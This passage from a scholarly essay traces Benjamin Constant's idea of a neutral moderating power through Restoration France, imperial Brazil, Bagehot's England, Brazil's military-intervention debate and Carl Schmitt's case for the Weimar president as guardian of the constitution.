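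Constant gives two main reasons why the members would not use this authority for themselves. They have their own interest in preserving the constitution, and they cannot give orders to citizens. He thought that if they tried to, the other authorities would not obey them. The second reason depends on other people having a good deal of courage, and in 1797 the soldiers had obeyed the directors.

Another safeguard in this arrangement is that the legislature appoints the executive, so a college that dismissed one government could not install its friends as the next. It could dissolve the legislature and hope for a friendlier one, but voters would elect the new legislature. Constant gave up this safeguard when he moved to a king, who both dismisses ministers and appoints their successors.

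The college has weaknesses that a king does not. It decides by voting, so a conflict between the legislature and the executive could continue inside it, as party conflict did among the Pennsylvania censors. An interest in preserving the constitution would not settle the dispute if each side believed it was defending the constitution. Somebody also has to appoint the members, and although life tenure protects them from whoever appointed them, it protects partisan members as much as impartial ones.

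### Why Constant turned to a hereditary king

By 1814 Constant had given up the college. Carius writes that he now refused the neutral power to any republican head of state, as the former royal minister Jacques Necker had before him. Constant thought an elected president would have too little permanence and dignity for it, and that placing such a person above the ministers and declaring him inviolable would be useless.

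The difficulty of appointing a neutral head of state helps to explain the change. In 1789 Sieyès had said that the inventor who first used a regulator took care not to place it outside the machine. Sieyès treated the head of state as one of the nation's representatives and let another institution select him. Constant wanted the regulator outside the machine, so the head of state could not owe his position to the powers he had to judge, or to the parties that controlled them. A hereditary king meets this condition because he inherits his position.

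Heredity has two further advantages in Constant's theory. The king already holds the highest position, so he cannot hope for promotion, whereas a member of a college might hope to become a consul. People also respect a king for his family's past before he has done anything, while an appointed arbiter has to earn respect through his decisions.

All of this depends on the dynasty's circumstances. Louis XVIII inherited his claim, but he owed his return in 1814 to foreign armies, and royalists who had shared his exile expected rewards. Revolutionaries had executed his brother, so memories of his family divided the French. A king also can't be promoted, but he can still try to expand the powers of his office.

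### The Additional Act

The timing of Constant's change of mind suggests a less flattering explanation, that he adapted his theory to the regime in power. He designed a republican arbiter under the republic and a royal one once France had a king again. On 19 March 1815, the day before Napoleon re-entered Paris, Constant published a newspaper article comparing Napoleon to Attila and Genghis Khan and promising not to crawl from one ruler to another. A few weeks later he was drafting Napoleon's new constitution, the Additional Act to the Constitutions of the Empire.

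The Act contained many of the provisions that Constant had recommended to the Bourbons. The emperor could appoint an unlimited number of hereditary peers. He could dissolve the elected chamber, provided that a new one met within six months. A minister had to countersign every act of government. The Act also forbade any proposal to restore the Bourbons, the family whose traditions were supposed to support the neutral power in 1814.

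Jaume argues that the constitutional monarchy described in the *Principles of Politics* is a theoretical model that matches neither England nor the Additional Act. This counts somewhat in Constant's favour, because a writer who only wanted to please Napoleon could have defended the Act as it stood.

Much of the manuscript survived in Constant's later theory, which is the best evidence that he was not purely an opportunist. The arbiter still dissolves chambers and removes governments, still has no authority to punish individuals, and still resembles a judge among the powers. Constant evidently believed in this office before he had a ruler to fill it. But his additions for a king all strengthen the ruler, who now chooses the ministers, vetoes laws and creates peers. Some of these powers came from the English example, and some made the theory easier for a monarch to accept. Constant's belief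 in the office therefore looks sincere, but his choice of a king to hold it looks more like an adjustment to whoever was in power.

The argument from heredity fit Napoleon especially badly. He had founded his own dynasty and had just recovered the throne with the help of soldiers. His earlier career also showed that high office does not end ambition, since he rose from First Consul in 1799 to consul for life in 1802 and hereditary emperor in 1804. He had little time to show whether he could behave differently under the Additional Act, because he lost at Waterloo in June 1815 and abdicated.

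### What could replace heredity

A republic can imitate the king's lack of further ambition by appointing an arbiter for life and barring him from every other office, as Sieyès proposed for his College. France adopted a similar body in its constitution of December 1799, which turned the College into the Conservative Senate. Its members sat for life and could annul unconstitutional acts.

The Senate did not restrain Bonaparte. It proclaimed him consul for life in 1802 and approved the hereditary empire in 1804, while he rewarded favoured senators with estates and extra income. It deposed him in April 1814, when enemy armies were already in Paris. The senators held their seats for life, but they could still gain from the man they were supposed to watch. Life tenure therefore has to come with a ban on gifts, honours, other offices and posts for relatives.

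A head of state appointed for life can also still want to pass the office on to his children, which heredity already guarantees a king. Sieyès expected that a Grand Elector appointed for life would not want to extend his position, but Bonaparte took a hereditary throne two years after becoming consul for life.

A lottery could remove the debt to a party. In a newspaper account of Sieyès's plan, which Carius reports, the College holds elections for the next Grand Elector in advance and seals the results in six urns. When the office falls vacant, a draw decides which urn to open. A candidate could not be sure whose support he needed, and no group could be sure its candidate would win. A lottery among qualified people shares this advantage with hereditary succession, and it also allows some selection for ability, which hereditary succession does not. But if one party controls the list of candidates,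 the draw only decides which of its members gets the office.

Inherited respect is much harder to replace. Sieyès hoped that a large income and ceremonies would give the Grand Elector some of a king's dignity, but Bonaparte's joke shows how easily people could laugh at such an office. An appointed body may earn respect over several decades of fair decisions, but it needs respect from its first decision, because a government that loses a dispute must then decide whether to obey.

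Kelsen later claimed that the whole doctrine belongs to monarchy. That goes too far with regard to independence, because life tenure, a strict ban on rewards and a lottery could together provide most of the independence Constant expected from hereditary succession. They could not provide the respect a dynasty accumulates, but in 1815 Constant was willing to accept a head of state who lacked it.

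## What kings and emperors did with moderating powers

### France from 1816 to 1830

Under the Charter of 1814, the French king could appoint ministers, dissolve the elected chamber, create any number of peers, veto laws absolutely and pardon offenders. Constant had given his neutral king the same powers, so the reigns of Louis XVIII and Charles X are a reasonable first test of his theory. The test is imperfect because the Charter also gave the king the executive power, which Constant wanted the ministers to hold. Still, according to *A chave de toda a organização política* (Lynch, 2024), Constant considered it enough if the king left everyday administration to his ministers in practice. *Constant et Chateaubriand, deux défenses de la Monarchie* (Travers, 2004) quotes an 1819 article in which Constant predicted that the Charter would satisfy every real need of government if people applied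 it in good faith.

Louis XVIII gave Constant some grounds for hope. In 1815 the voters returned a chamber more royalist than the king, and its majority wanted revenge on everyone who had served the Revolution or Napoleon. Although this majority claimed to be the king's own party, Louis dissolved the chamber in September 1816, and the next election produced a moderate majority that could work with his ministers. He acted partly out of self-interest, since the foreign powers whose troops still occupied part of France wanted a calmer government. But this fits Constant's theory, which attributed an interest in calm to kings.

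His brother Charles X, who succeeded him in 1824, at first accepted the results of the system too. In November 1827 he dissolved the chamber and created 76 new peers. The opposition won the election, and in January 1828 he replaced his ministers with a moderate government under the Viscount of Martignac. Charles disliked it from the start, and in August 1829 he dismissed it and brought in Prince Jules de Polignac, a personal friend whom most of the chamber distrusted as an enemy of the Charter.

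In March 1830 the deputies voted 221 to 181 to tell the king, in a formal address, that his government and the wishes of the people no longer agreed. Charles could have dismissed Polignac, but he dissolved the chamber in May. In a June proclamation he told voters that the deputies had offended him and asked them, as their king and father, to do their duty. The opposition won about 270 seats.

By Constant's theory, the election should have settled the dispute, because dissolving a chamber is an appeal to the nation. Instead, on 25 July, Charles signed four ordinances that suspended the freedom of the press, dissolved the new chamber before it had met, changed the electoral law to deprive many merchants and manufacturers of the vote, and called another election under the new rules. He relied on article 14 of the Charter, which let the king issue the ordinances needed to carry out the laws and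 keep the state safe. He lost Paris after three days of fighting and abdicated on 2 August.

Of Constant's six conditions for neutrality, Charles first broke the one requiring him to have no interest in either side's victory. He wanted Polignac to win, and by campaigning for him he also gave up his place outside the active powers and lost the public respect on which his position depended. He did all of this lawfully, with powers that Constant had defended. Only the ordinances broke the rule against acting in the other powers' place, because changing the laws on elections and the press required the consent of both chambers. They also came close to breaking the rule against punishment, since they allowed the police to seize the presses of newspapers that printed without permission. Charles clearly met only the condition of permanence, which did not make him calmer.

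Constant's last safeguard, the reluctance of ministers to defy public opinion, also failed, because several of them countersigned the ordinances. In December 1830 the Chamber of Peers sentenced four of them to life imprisonment, so countersignature helped identify whom to punish but had not prevented the ordinances. François-René de Chateaubriand, a royalist writer who defended the Charter, had seen a more practical obstacle to despotism years earlier. Travers quotes him as saying that a despot needs what Bonaparte had, 600,000 devoted soldiers and an arm of iron, and that he doesn't know how to make a despot out of a Bourbon. In July 1830 much of the French army was in Algiers.

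A defender of Constant can reply that Charles was never a neutral king, because the Charter made him head of the executive. That explains the ordinances better than the crisis that led to them. A king without executive power could still have appointed Polignac, dissolved the chamber and ignored the election result. He could not have invoked article 14, so France would have had a ministry that could not pass a budget and a king who refused to dismiss it.

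### The moderating power in Brazil's constitution

Brazil became independent in 1822 under Pedro I, the son of the king of Portugal. An elected assembly began to draft a constitution in 1823, but Pedro sent troops to dissolve the assembly and issued his own constitution in March 1824. It was the first constitution to make Constant's idea a separate power of the state, called the moderating power (*poder moderador*).

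According to Lynch's account of how the idea reached Brazil, the statesman José Bonifácio proposed something closer to the republican models in 1821, with a tribunal to settle disputes between the legislature and the executive and a body of censors to watch over both. After independence, the emperor's advisers preferred a monarch, and they used Constant to argue that every constitutional king could veto laws and dissolve the chamber. But they disagreed about how much he should do. José Joaquim Carneiro de Campos, who later drafted the constitution, described an arbiter. He told the assembly that the moderating power was an extreme remedy for cases in which no ordinary and peaceful means could prevent harm to the state. Another deputy, João Severiano Maciel da Costa, described a monarch who governs, a sentinel who never sleeps, who moves and directs everything, and who needs officials to be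 his eyes and arms across the country.

In the official text, *Constituição Politica* (1824), article 98 calls the moderating power the key to the whole political organisation. It gives this power to the emperor alone, as supreme head of the nation and its first representative, so that he may watch without pause over the independence, balance and harmony of the other powers. Article 99 makes him inviolable, sacred and free of all responsibility. Article 101 lists what he may do, and most of the list has a counterpart in Constant:

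| Matter | Constant's king | Brazil's emperor |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Appoints and dismisses them freely | The same |
| Elected chamber | Dissolves it and calls an election | Dissolves it when the salvation of the state requires it, and must call another at once |
| Upper chamber | Creates hereditary peers without limit (1815) | Picks each senator, who serves for life, from three candidates whom the electors have chosen |
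| Laws | Absolute veto | Suspensive veto, which lapses if the next two legislatures present the same bill again |
| Judges | Appoints them (1814) | Suspends them after complaints; appoints them as head of the executive |
| Sentences | Pardons | Pardons, reduces penalties and grants amnesties |
| Provinces | No special power | Approves or provisionally suspends the resolutions of provincial councils |

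The emperor had to consult the Council of State, a body of up to ten advisers whom he appointed for life, before using most of these powers. The only one he could use without consulting it was the choice of ministers, which turned out to be the most important.

Brazilian liberals have long argued that this text betrayed Constant. *Poder Moderador e Forças Armadas* (Continentino and Figueiredo, 2026) cites an attack published in 1824 by the Carmelite friar Joaquim da Silva Rabelo, known as Frei Caneca, who called the moderating power the "master key" of the nation's oppression and objected that nobody had elected its holder. Lynch thinks the charge of betrayal is mostly wrong. He points out that the constitutions of Britain, Sweden, France, the Netherlands and Norway all gave their monarchs similar powers under the heading of the executive, and that wherever the Brazilians changed Constant's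 list, they made it more liberal. The table supports him on the veto and the upper chamber.

But Lynch also identifies the change that caused the damage. The moderating power itself replaced Constant's distinction between royal and executive power as the "key", and the two offices merged because article 102 also made the emperor head of the executive. He exercised executive power through his ministers, and it included appointing judges, bishops, military commanders and civil officials, making treaties and declaring war.

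The constitution also left it unclear whether anyone had to answer for the emperor's acts under the moderating power, such as dissolving the chamber. Article 132 requires a minister's signature on every act of the executive power, but the chapter on the moderating power contains no such rule.

### Pedro II and the crisis of 1868

Pedro I abdicated in April 1831, after crowds in Rio de Janeiro, joined by troops, demanded the return of ministers he had dismissed. Regents governed for his five-year-old son, Pedro II, until 1840, when parliament declared the boy of age at fourteen. He reigned until 1889.

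Pedro II dissolved the chamber eleven times, in 1842, 1844, 1849, 1863, 1868, 1872, 1878, 1881, 1884, 1885 and 1889. Each time, the party whose cabinet held the election won it. The election after the 1868 dissolution returned only Conservatives, and the one after the 1878 dissolution returned only Liberals.

The election results exaggerated how far voters had changed their minds. Until 1881, citizens met in parish assemblies to choose electors, who then chose the deputies. When the emperor appointed a new cabinet, it replaced the presidents of the provinces, the police chiefs and many local officials with its own supporters. These officials decided who could vote and who had won, so Brazil's elections were not the appeal to the people that Constant had in mind.

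In 1868 this became a public scandal. Brazil was at war with Paraguay, and the Liberal prime minister, Zacarias de Góis e Vasconcelos, was on bad terms with the army's commander, the Marquis of Caxias, a Conservative. Pedro wanted to fight until the Paraguayan ruler was gone, and thought he needed Caxias to do it. In July he chose a new senator from the usual list of three. Zacarias called it a bad choice, refused to take responsibility for it and resigned. Although Zacarias had a large majority in the chamber, the emperor asked a Conservative, the Viscount of Itaboraí, to form the next government. The deputies immediately voted against it, 85 to 10, and Pedro dissolved the chamber.

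On 17 July José Tomás Nabuco de Araújo, a Liberal senator, set out what had happened as a chain:

1. The moderating power may call whomever it likes to form a ministry.
2. That person holds the election, because he has to.
3. The election makes the majority.

He said this was Brazil's representative system. If his argument was right, the emperor chose the majority that was supposed to control his ministers, and parliament could never show the emperor that he had chosen badly.

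Nabuco's argument depends mainly on its second step, and whether that step holds depends on how a country votes. In 1881 a reform introduced direct elections, and the Conservative opposition won more than a third of the seats while two of the Liberal ministers lost theirs. The reform also disenfranchised more than four-fifths of existing voters. The argument therefore does not refute every neutral power, but it does show that the tools are only as neutral as the elections they trigger, and that an arbiter who also heads the executive has appointed, through his ministers, the people who run those elections.

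Pedro's defenders cite the same facts in his favor. They argue that since no cabinet ever lost an election, an opposition party could reach office only if the emperor brought it in, and that by alternating the two parties he gave both a reason not to rebel. This argument has considerable merit. The empire's last big party revolt ended in 1849, while much of Spanish America went through one civil war after another. But few political decisions are larger than deciding when each party's turn has come. Pedro often made that decision conscientiously, and in 1868 he made it to further his own war policy, much as the Prussian king backed Bismarck for the sake of the army.

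Zacarias and Itaboraí also disagreed about the legal question behind the crisis. In an 1860 book on the nature and limits of the moderating power, Zacarias argued that ministers had to answer for the emperor's moderating acts as well as his executive ones. Otherwise, because the emperor himself could not be held responsible, nobody would answer for some of the most important acts of the state. Zacarias wanted the rule that French liberals had made famous, that the king reigns but does not govern. Itaboraí replied that the emperor reigns, governs and administers.

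Lynch places the two men within a wider debate. Liberals wanted to subordinate the moderating power to parliament, while Conservatives such as the Viscount of Uruguai and José Antônio Pimenta Bueno defended its independence as the element that kept the regime stable. The Conservatives had a serious point, because if a minister must sign before the emperor can dismiss the ministry or dissolve the chamber, the minister can refuse, and the ministry then controls the power meant to restrain it. Zacarias had an equally serious point, which was that an emperor who needs nobody's consent answers to nobody. Neither man could have an arbiter who was both independent enough to restrain politicians and accountable for his acts.

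The events of 1868 also count against Constant's belief that the friends of a fallen minister attack the new ministry and leave the monarch alone. The defeated Liberals blamed the emperor's "personal power", and in 1870 some of them helped found a republican movement. Disputes over slavery and the army's grievances did more to bring Pedro down, but very few people defended him when the army deposed him in November 1889.

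### A monarch who is consulted

In Britain, meanwhile, the monarch was becoming more neutral and less powerful. Walter Bagehot, in *The English Constitution*, described the system as it stood in 1865 and 1866. The Queen has no veto, he writes, and "must sign her own death-warrant" if both Houses send it to her. Nor is she the executive, as George III had been. George's minister Lord North hated the American war but carried it on because the king approved of it. By Bagehot's time the prime minister had taken over the role of executive.

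In Bagehot's summary, the sovereign is left with the right to be consulted, the right to encourage and the right to warn. Ministers must tell the monarch what they intend and listen to her objections. She can explain why she thinks a measure is a mistake, but if they persist, she gives way and they carry the responsibility. A monarch who has reigned for decades may remember how a similar measure failed under an earlier government, so a sensible minister will hesitate before ignoring her.

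Bagehot thinks this restraint protects the respect that the monarch's influence depends on. If politicians bring the Queen into their fights, the losers will stop revering her, and "she will become one combatant among many". Charles X's proclamation to the voters of 1830 had that effect.

The monarch may still have a real choice of prime minister when the largest party is divided over its leader. When the party agrees, Bagehot says, the best sovereign can do no good and the worst no harm, because she has to appoint that leader. Even when the party is divided, her choice can be narrow. In 1880 Queen Victoria, who detested William Gladstone, tried to give the government to another Liberal, Lord Hartington. He told her that only Gladstone could lead it, and she appointed Gladstone. Her partiality did not change who governed Britain, whereas Pedro's decision in 1868 did change who governed Brazil.

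Under the British arrangement, the monarch stays neutral by giving up most of the decisions that Constant wanted a neutral power to make. Dissolution, for instance, passed to the prime minister, who leads one of the parties and can choose a moment that suits it. Constant had warned against leaving the restoring force with an active power, but Britain avoided the danger because a prime minister who misjudged the voters lost office.

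Bagehot thought some countries needed a more active monarch. Where cabinet government is new, he argued, ministers are too weak to act boldly without the king's traditional strength behind them. He blamed Louis-Philippe, the king who replaced Charles X, for failing to support his minister François Guizot against the Paris crowds in February 1848. This is hard to reconcile with his advice to keep the crown out of political combat. A king who uses his reserve power to save an unpopular minister has taken a side, as Charles had, and puts himself at risk if that side loses.

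### The armed forces as a moderating power

Brazil's first republican constitution, of 1891, abolished the moderating power, and no later one restored it. The idea survived in the army, which had ended the monarchy and then intervened in politics repeatedly, most recently with the dictatorship of 1964 to 1985. Article 142 of the present constitution, adopted in 1988, places the armed forces under the supreme authority of the president and charges them with defending the country, guaranteeing the constitutional powers and, on the initiative of any of these powers, guaranteeing law and order. Some jurists and politicians read this as allowing the military to intervene in conflicts between the president, Congress and the courts.

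Continentino and Figueiredo show that the wording came partly from the military. Ricardo Fiuza, the deputy who drafted the relevant report in 1987, admitted that three army colonels had helped him and that he had received part of the text ready-made. Fernando Henrique Cardoso, then a member of the assembly and later president, said that the armed forces had always liked having the moderating function, and that under a parliamentary system it should go to an elected president. The assembly kept a presidential system and the phrase about law and order.

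OnCuba News' *Tribunal Supremo de Brasil rechaza tesis sobre intervención militar* reports that Jair Bolsonaro, president from 2019 to 2022, presented this reading of article 142 to his ministers at a meeting in April 2020. After he lost the 2022 election, demonstrators cited the article when they demanded that the armed forces intervene and annul the result. On 8 January 2023, crowds of his supporters stormed the buildings of Congress, the presidency and the Supreme Court. The authorities later found a draft decree that, according to Continentino and Figueiredo, would have declared a state of defence, a form of emergency rule, to "restore" the correctness of the election.

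The claim appeals to people because the military has permanence and some public respect, two things that Constant asked of a neutral power. Continentino and Figueiredo cite figures showing that only 34 per cent of Brazilians trusted the armed forces in 2023, down from 45 per cent in 2019, but this was still a larger share than trusted any other institution. The military lacks nearly everything else that Constant asked for, and it can take over the work of the other powers whenever they fail to resist.

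The Supreme Court took up the question in a case brought by the Democratic Labour Party. In the leading opinion, Justice Luiz Fux (2024) argued that the theory of the armed forces as a moderating power assumes they are neutral and keep their distance from all three powers. But the constitution makes the president their commander, so the theory would put the executive above Congress and the courts. Fux added that this contradicts even Constant's theory and would repeat what happened under the constitution of 1824. He also quoted General Euler Bentes Monteiro, who had warned the drafters in 1987 that a constitutional right to intervene would place the military above the state.

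The party had asked the court to confine the military's constitutional missions to federal intervention in a state and two formal states of emergency. Fux refused because governments had lawfully used soldiers to guard elections and the 2016 Olympics. He proposed that the military could help restore public security in serious cases, for a limited time and after ordinary policing had failed, but that no president could use it against another branch of government, even if one of the branches asked him to. Justice Flávio Dino called the military's supposed moderating power a "delirious" theoretical construction, and the court unanimously rejected it in April 2024.

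Fux's reasoning is sound as a reading of the text, but the court had a stake in the outcome. Bolsonaro's supporters had wanted the army to act against the judges in particular, and Fux relied on article 102, which makes the Supreme Court the guardian of the constitution. His ruling thus confirmed that the judges, rather than the army, had the last word.

In September 2025 a panel of the same court convicted Bolsonaro of attempting a coup and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. It also convicted three generals and an admiral. Fux was the only judge on the panel who voted to acquit Bolsonaro. Early in 2026 Continentino and Figueiredo wrote that the movement for a military moderating power was still alive and had the support of a significant part of the public. They doubt that punishing the participants in the 8 January attack will be enough, and they want Brazil to revise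 the constitutional provisions on civilian control, since past coups went ahead without a good legal argument.

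## Schmitt's argument that an elected president can be the neutral power

Constant never defined the word "neutral", and by 1931 Germans were using it for so many purposes that Carl Schmitt thought it might become useless. People who wanted a government that could make decisions called for neutrality, and so did people who wanted technicians to run the state without political decisions. In *O Guardião da Constituição*, the Portuguese edition of his 1931 book *Der Hüter der Verfassung*, Schmitt (2007) separates eight meanings of the word. Four are ways of avoiding a decision, and four can lead to one.

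To illustrate each meaning, suppose the residents of a block of flats share a courtyard. Half want to park in it and half want a garden, so they look for someone neutral to deal with the matter. The first four rows of the table list the meanings that avoid a decision.

| Meaning of "neutral" | Schmitt's example | In the courtyard |
|---|---|---|
| Non-intervention | Frederick the Great, who called himself neutral between Rome and Geneva | The manager stays out of it, so anyone who arrives with a car parks there. |
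| A tool open to all | The post and the telephone | The manager rents out the space by the day to anyone who follows the booking rules. |
| Equal chances | Equal voting rights | The residents vote every year, and the losing side can try again. |
| Parity | A state that treats several churches alike | Each side gets half the courtyard, or half the seats on a committee that then ties. |
| A judge who applies a norm | The ordinary courts | If the lease bans vehicles, the manager enforces the ban. If it has no rule on vehicles, he has nothing to apply. |
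| Disinterested expertise | An independent assessor | An engineer can find out whether the ground will carry cars, but not whether the residents should want them there. |
| The whole that contains the parties | A state that settles internal conflicts in the common interest | A chair whom all the residents have elected decides what is best for the building. |
| The outsider | The British between Hindus and Muslims in India | The bank that holds the mortgage decides. It has no favourite, but the residents have lost control of their courtyard. |

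Avoiding a decision often helps one side. If the manager stays out of the quarrel, the drivers get what they want, just as doing nothing in a budget deadlock helps ministers who refuse to resign. Parity works when there are few groups and nobody disputes their relative strength. Otherwise somebody has to decide which groups count, as in Schmitt's example of political parties that all want time on the radio.

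Schmitt was more troubled by the idea of equal chances for all parties. Article 76 of the Weimar constitution allowed amendments by a two-thirds majority, and most German jurists thought it set no limit on what such a majority could change. Schmitt argued that on this reading any party with enough votes could lawfully set up a soviet republic, a National Socialist state or an old-style monarchy. Until then, he argued, the government could not even give the republic's supporters an advantage in broadcasting. He had reason to worry, because the National Socialists had become the second-largest party in the Reichstag in September 1930.

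Schmitt accepts that judges and experts can be neutral and still decide, but only within limits. A judge needs a rule to apply, and experts who work in the industry concerned have a stake in the answer, while those without a stake often lack inside knowledge. He adds that politicians will either influence who is appointed and use the rulings as cover, or lose interest in the experts and judges and ignore them. He does not ask whether politicians would treat the presidency the same way.

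Germany already had some experience with neutral outsiders. The agreements on war reparations had made its central bank and national railway largely independent of German parties, because the creditor states wanted to ensure they were paid. Schmitt feared that if Germans could no longer form a political will, foreign governments would form one for them.

The remaining sense of neutrality, and the one Schmitt needs, is that of the whole that contains the parties. It is the only sense on his list that yields a political decision and keeps that decision inside the country. He insists that this neutrality requires strength, because an arbiter who can't resist powerful groups will not stay impartial for long.

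It is also the hardest to check. The residents can compare the manager's ruling with the lease or ask a second engineer for an opinion. But if the chair says that parking is best for the building as a whole, the residents who wanted a garden can only reply that he has sided with the drivers.

The Marxist theorist Karl Korsch raised this difficulty in a short review, *Carl Schmitt* (Korsch, 1932). He found Schmitt's criticism of liberal parliaments convincing, but thought that a stronger state would intensify class conflict instead of overcoming it. He also pointed out that the history of constitutional guardians begins with the ephors of Sparta. According to a passage that Schmitt himself quotes, their main task was to protect the existing order against a revolt of the helots, the Spartans' serfs. The objection doesn't depend on Marxism, because the ephors guarded the whole of Sparta only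 if the helots are not counted as part of it.

In *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship*, Vinx finds the same gap in Schmitt's idea of the people. In *Constitutional Theory* (1928), Schmitt held that a people creates its constitution by a founding decision about how it wants to live. Vinx argues that this decision turns everyone who rejects it into an enemy, whom the state may silence or remove, so the "whole" that the guardian speaks for can be much smaller than the population.

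### From the party state to the president

The case for the president in Schmitt's book has five premises:

1. Organised parties and interests have taken over parliament, which can no longer form a common political will.
2. Courts cannot settle open political disputes, because a judge is independent only as someone who applies the law, and a constitution seldom contains a rule definite enough to apply.
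3. An arbiter who stood above the parties to a conflict would be sovereign, so the guardian of the constitution must stand beside them.
4. Constant described an office of this kind.
5. The Weimar president fits the description. The whole people elects him for seven years, he is hard to remove, and he has powers that do not depend on parliament.

He concludes that Germany already has a guardian of its constitution and does not need to create a court for the purpose.

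Schmitt's first premise describes what he calls the pluralist party state. In Vinx's summary, nineteenth-century members of parliament came from similar backgrounds and shared an opponent in the king's government. They agreed fairly often and mistook this for the result of reasoned debate. Then the vote spread to all classes, the monarchs fell, and the parties began to use legislation to impose their supporters' interests.

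Schmitt says that by 1931 coalition partners were dividing offices, incomes and other advantages by quota, and regarded the result as fair. In his view, a constitution that works like this is reduced to the rule that agreements must be kept. He compares such an agreement to a peace treaty because both presuppose that the sides could go to war, which inside a state means civil war.

This was a recognisable picture of the Reichstag in 1931, but it does not show that such a party system must end in paralysis. The state of Prussia had much the same parties and also elected its parliament by proportional representation, yet Otto Braun led coalition governments there for most of the period from 1920 to 1932.

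The third premise depends on a distinction between two kinds of arbiter. A "higher third" stands above the parties to a conflict and can impose an end to it. Schmitt says this arbiter would be the sovereign master of the state, not the guardian of its constitution. A "neutral third" stands beside the other powers and mediates between them, although he has some special powers. He needs a separate office because if parliament or the government also did this job, it would outweigh the other powers and could itself escape control. Constant had kept the restoring force separate from the active powers for nearly the same reason.

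Schmitt's scheme still has a higher third, the people, who decide between the Reichstag and the president in elections and referendums. This account fits two of the president's powers well. When he dissolves the Reichstag or sends one of its laws to a referendum, he chooses the moment, but the voters settle the conflict.

The distinction between standing beside other powers and standing above them is harder to keep when the president acts for the whole people. Schmitt writes in his last chapter that an office's connection with the whole people ought to make it superior to social and economic groups. He could say that the president stands beside the Reichstag and the cabinet, and above the parties and interest groups, but his first premise is that the parties control the Reichstag. If the president is superior to the parties, he can hardly be the equal of the chamber they control.

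Schmitt supports the fifth premise by quoting Friedrich Naumann, a liberal member of the assembly that wrote the constitution in 1919. Naumann expected proportional representation to produce many parties and chancellors who depended on coalitions. He thought this would increase the need for somebody who kept the whole in view and could act if the Reichstag failed to produce a majority. Schmitt adds that the president may not sit in the Reichstag and swears to defend the constitution. He takes this oath as a plain statement that the president is the constitution's guardian.

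Most of these features show that the president is independent of the Reichstag, but not that he is impartial between it and a chancellor he chose himself, or between it and his own office. Schmitt's comparison of different kinds of independence explains why. A judge's independence keeps him out of politics, while the president's lets him take part in politics without answering to a party. The president's independence is supposed to make a strong political will possible, and someone with such a will is likely to want a particular outcome.

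Direct election is supposed to connect the president with a people that can act as one body, without parties in between. Schmitt admits that one may doubt whether the office can stay out of party politics in the long run. He replies that the constitution of 1919 was a deliberate attempt to keep it out by democratic means, and that the German state rests on the hope that this will succeed, a hope Kelsen thought unfounded. With this reply, Schmitt moves from describing the office to asking his readers to want the attempt to work.

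### Authority without command

Schmitt also had to explain what a neutral head of state does if parliament makes the laws and ministers run the government. The German jurist Max von Seydel objected to the French liberals' rule that the king reigns but does not govern, arguing that if you subtract governing from reigning, nothing is left. German writers also often repeated Napoleon's remark about the fattened pig.

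Schmitt answers Seydel with the Roman distinction between *auctoritas*, standing that others defer to, and *potestas*, the legal power to command them. The Roman senate had *auctoritas* because magistrates found its advice hard to ignore. Schmitt thinks a judge, too, has much more *auctoritas* than *potestas*. In his view, a head of state who does not govern still has the authority that comes from representing the continuity of the state while governments come and go. Such a head of state mediates, protects and regulates, but only when needed and usually discreetly, and does not compete with the other powers to enlarge his own.

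Schmitt finds traces of the distinction in Constant, who mentions the senate as an example and in one important passage calls the king a neutral "authority" instead of a neutral "power". He concedes that Constant did not use the words consistently, and that no constitution can guarantee that a head of state has the character for this role, any more than it can guarantee that the chancellor is a great leader.

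Schmitt's best example is Friedrich Ebert, the Social Democrat who was president from 1919 to 1925. In the summer of 1922 Bavaria issued a decree that conflicted with a new federal law protecting the republic. Ebert could have used the army against Bavaria under article 48. Instead he wrote to its government that, as guardian of the constitution, he had a duty to work for the decree's repeal. The two sides eventually compromised.

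The example partly supports Schmitt, because Ebert helped to end a serious conflict without giving an order. But he was not neutral about the decree, because he wanted Bavaria to withdraw it. The Bavarians also knew that he could send troops. It is hard to tell how much they were moved by respect for his standing and how much by fear of the army, and the same will be true of any mediator who can use force.

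Critics complained that presidents were influencing negotiations through personal letters that no minister had countersigned. Schmitt replied that article 50 required a countersignature only for orders, not for suggestions. In 1928 Hindenburg, Ebert's successor, told the head of the constitutional tribunal that the president could not formally rule on a complaint against the government, and then took the government's side. Schmitt defended him. Schmitt is right that a mediator needs some freedom to write letters. But if the president acts as a neutral power mainly through informal influence, no minister has to answer for the most important part of his work.

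### The arbitrator in wage disputes

The most detailed model of a neutral third in the book comes from industrial relations. Under a decree of October 1923, employers and unions that could not agree on wages could go before a state conciliation chamber, where an impartial chairman sat with equal numbers of assessors from each side. Schmitt saw the chairman's position as a small-scale picture of the state in an industrial society. He describes four stages in the chairman's work:

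1. **Honest broker.** The chairman brings the two sides together and proposes terms, but they make the agreement themselves.
2. **Casting vote for the better case.** The two sides are evenly matched, so a disinterested third person can give victory to whichever is more nearly right. The idea comes from John Stuart Mill, who in 1861 described employers and workers as groups that balance each other.
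3. **Casting vote as one more power.** The state joins one side or the other as a bloc with its own weight, and the side it joins wins.
4. **Open decision by the state.** The state imposes a settlement in its own name and for the sake of the whole.

The difference between these stages mattered in January 1929, when the Reich Labour Court decided a case between iron and steel employers in the Düsseldorf region and three metalworkers' unions. The court held that an award required a majority of the chamber, so the chairman could not make one against the votes of both sides. Two years later a presidential decree allowed the chamber to call in two additional impartial members when the interest of the state urgently required it. Schmitt thought the state had begun to decide wage disputes itself and that the extra votes merely disguised this.

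Schmitt observes that each side praised the state's authority when an award favoured that side, and called the state an intruder in the economy when it did not. He also argues that the state can decide impartially only if the parties have not yet occupied every part of it and there are still forces among the people that no party has organised.

The model nevertheless weakens Schmitt's argument about the president. An honest broker stands beside the two sides, as a neutral third should, but he can't end the dispute if they refuse to settle. An official who imposes a wage can end it, but he stands above them, which is how Schmitt defined the higher third. Schmitt calls the official's power the fourth degree of neutrality, but by the definition he gave one chapter earlier, it is sovereignty over the dispute.

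The state also had a stake in the outcome. By 1931 Heinrich Brüning's government was trying to bring down wages and prices to deal with the economic crisis, so an arbitrator who decided in the interest of the state had a reason to prefer lower wages, even if he had nothing against the workers.

### Article 48 and the neutral third

Schmitt discusses emergency decrees before he introduces Constant. His chapter on article 48 ends by claiming that the president must be the guardian, because only he can still act against a divided parliament. Constant's theory then provides a respectable precedent for a power the president was already using.

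Schmitt argued that ten years of practice had extended the president's emergency power under article 48 in two ways. The president could now issue decrees with the force of law, and an emergency could be economic or financial as well as military. The highest courts had accepted the decrees, and Gerhard Anschütz held in the leading commentary on the constitution that they could regulate anything an ordinary federal law could.

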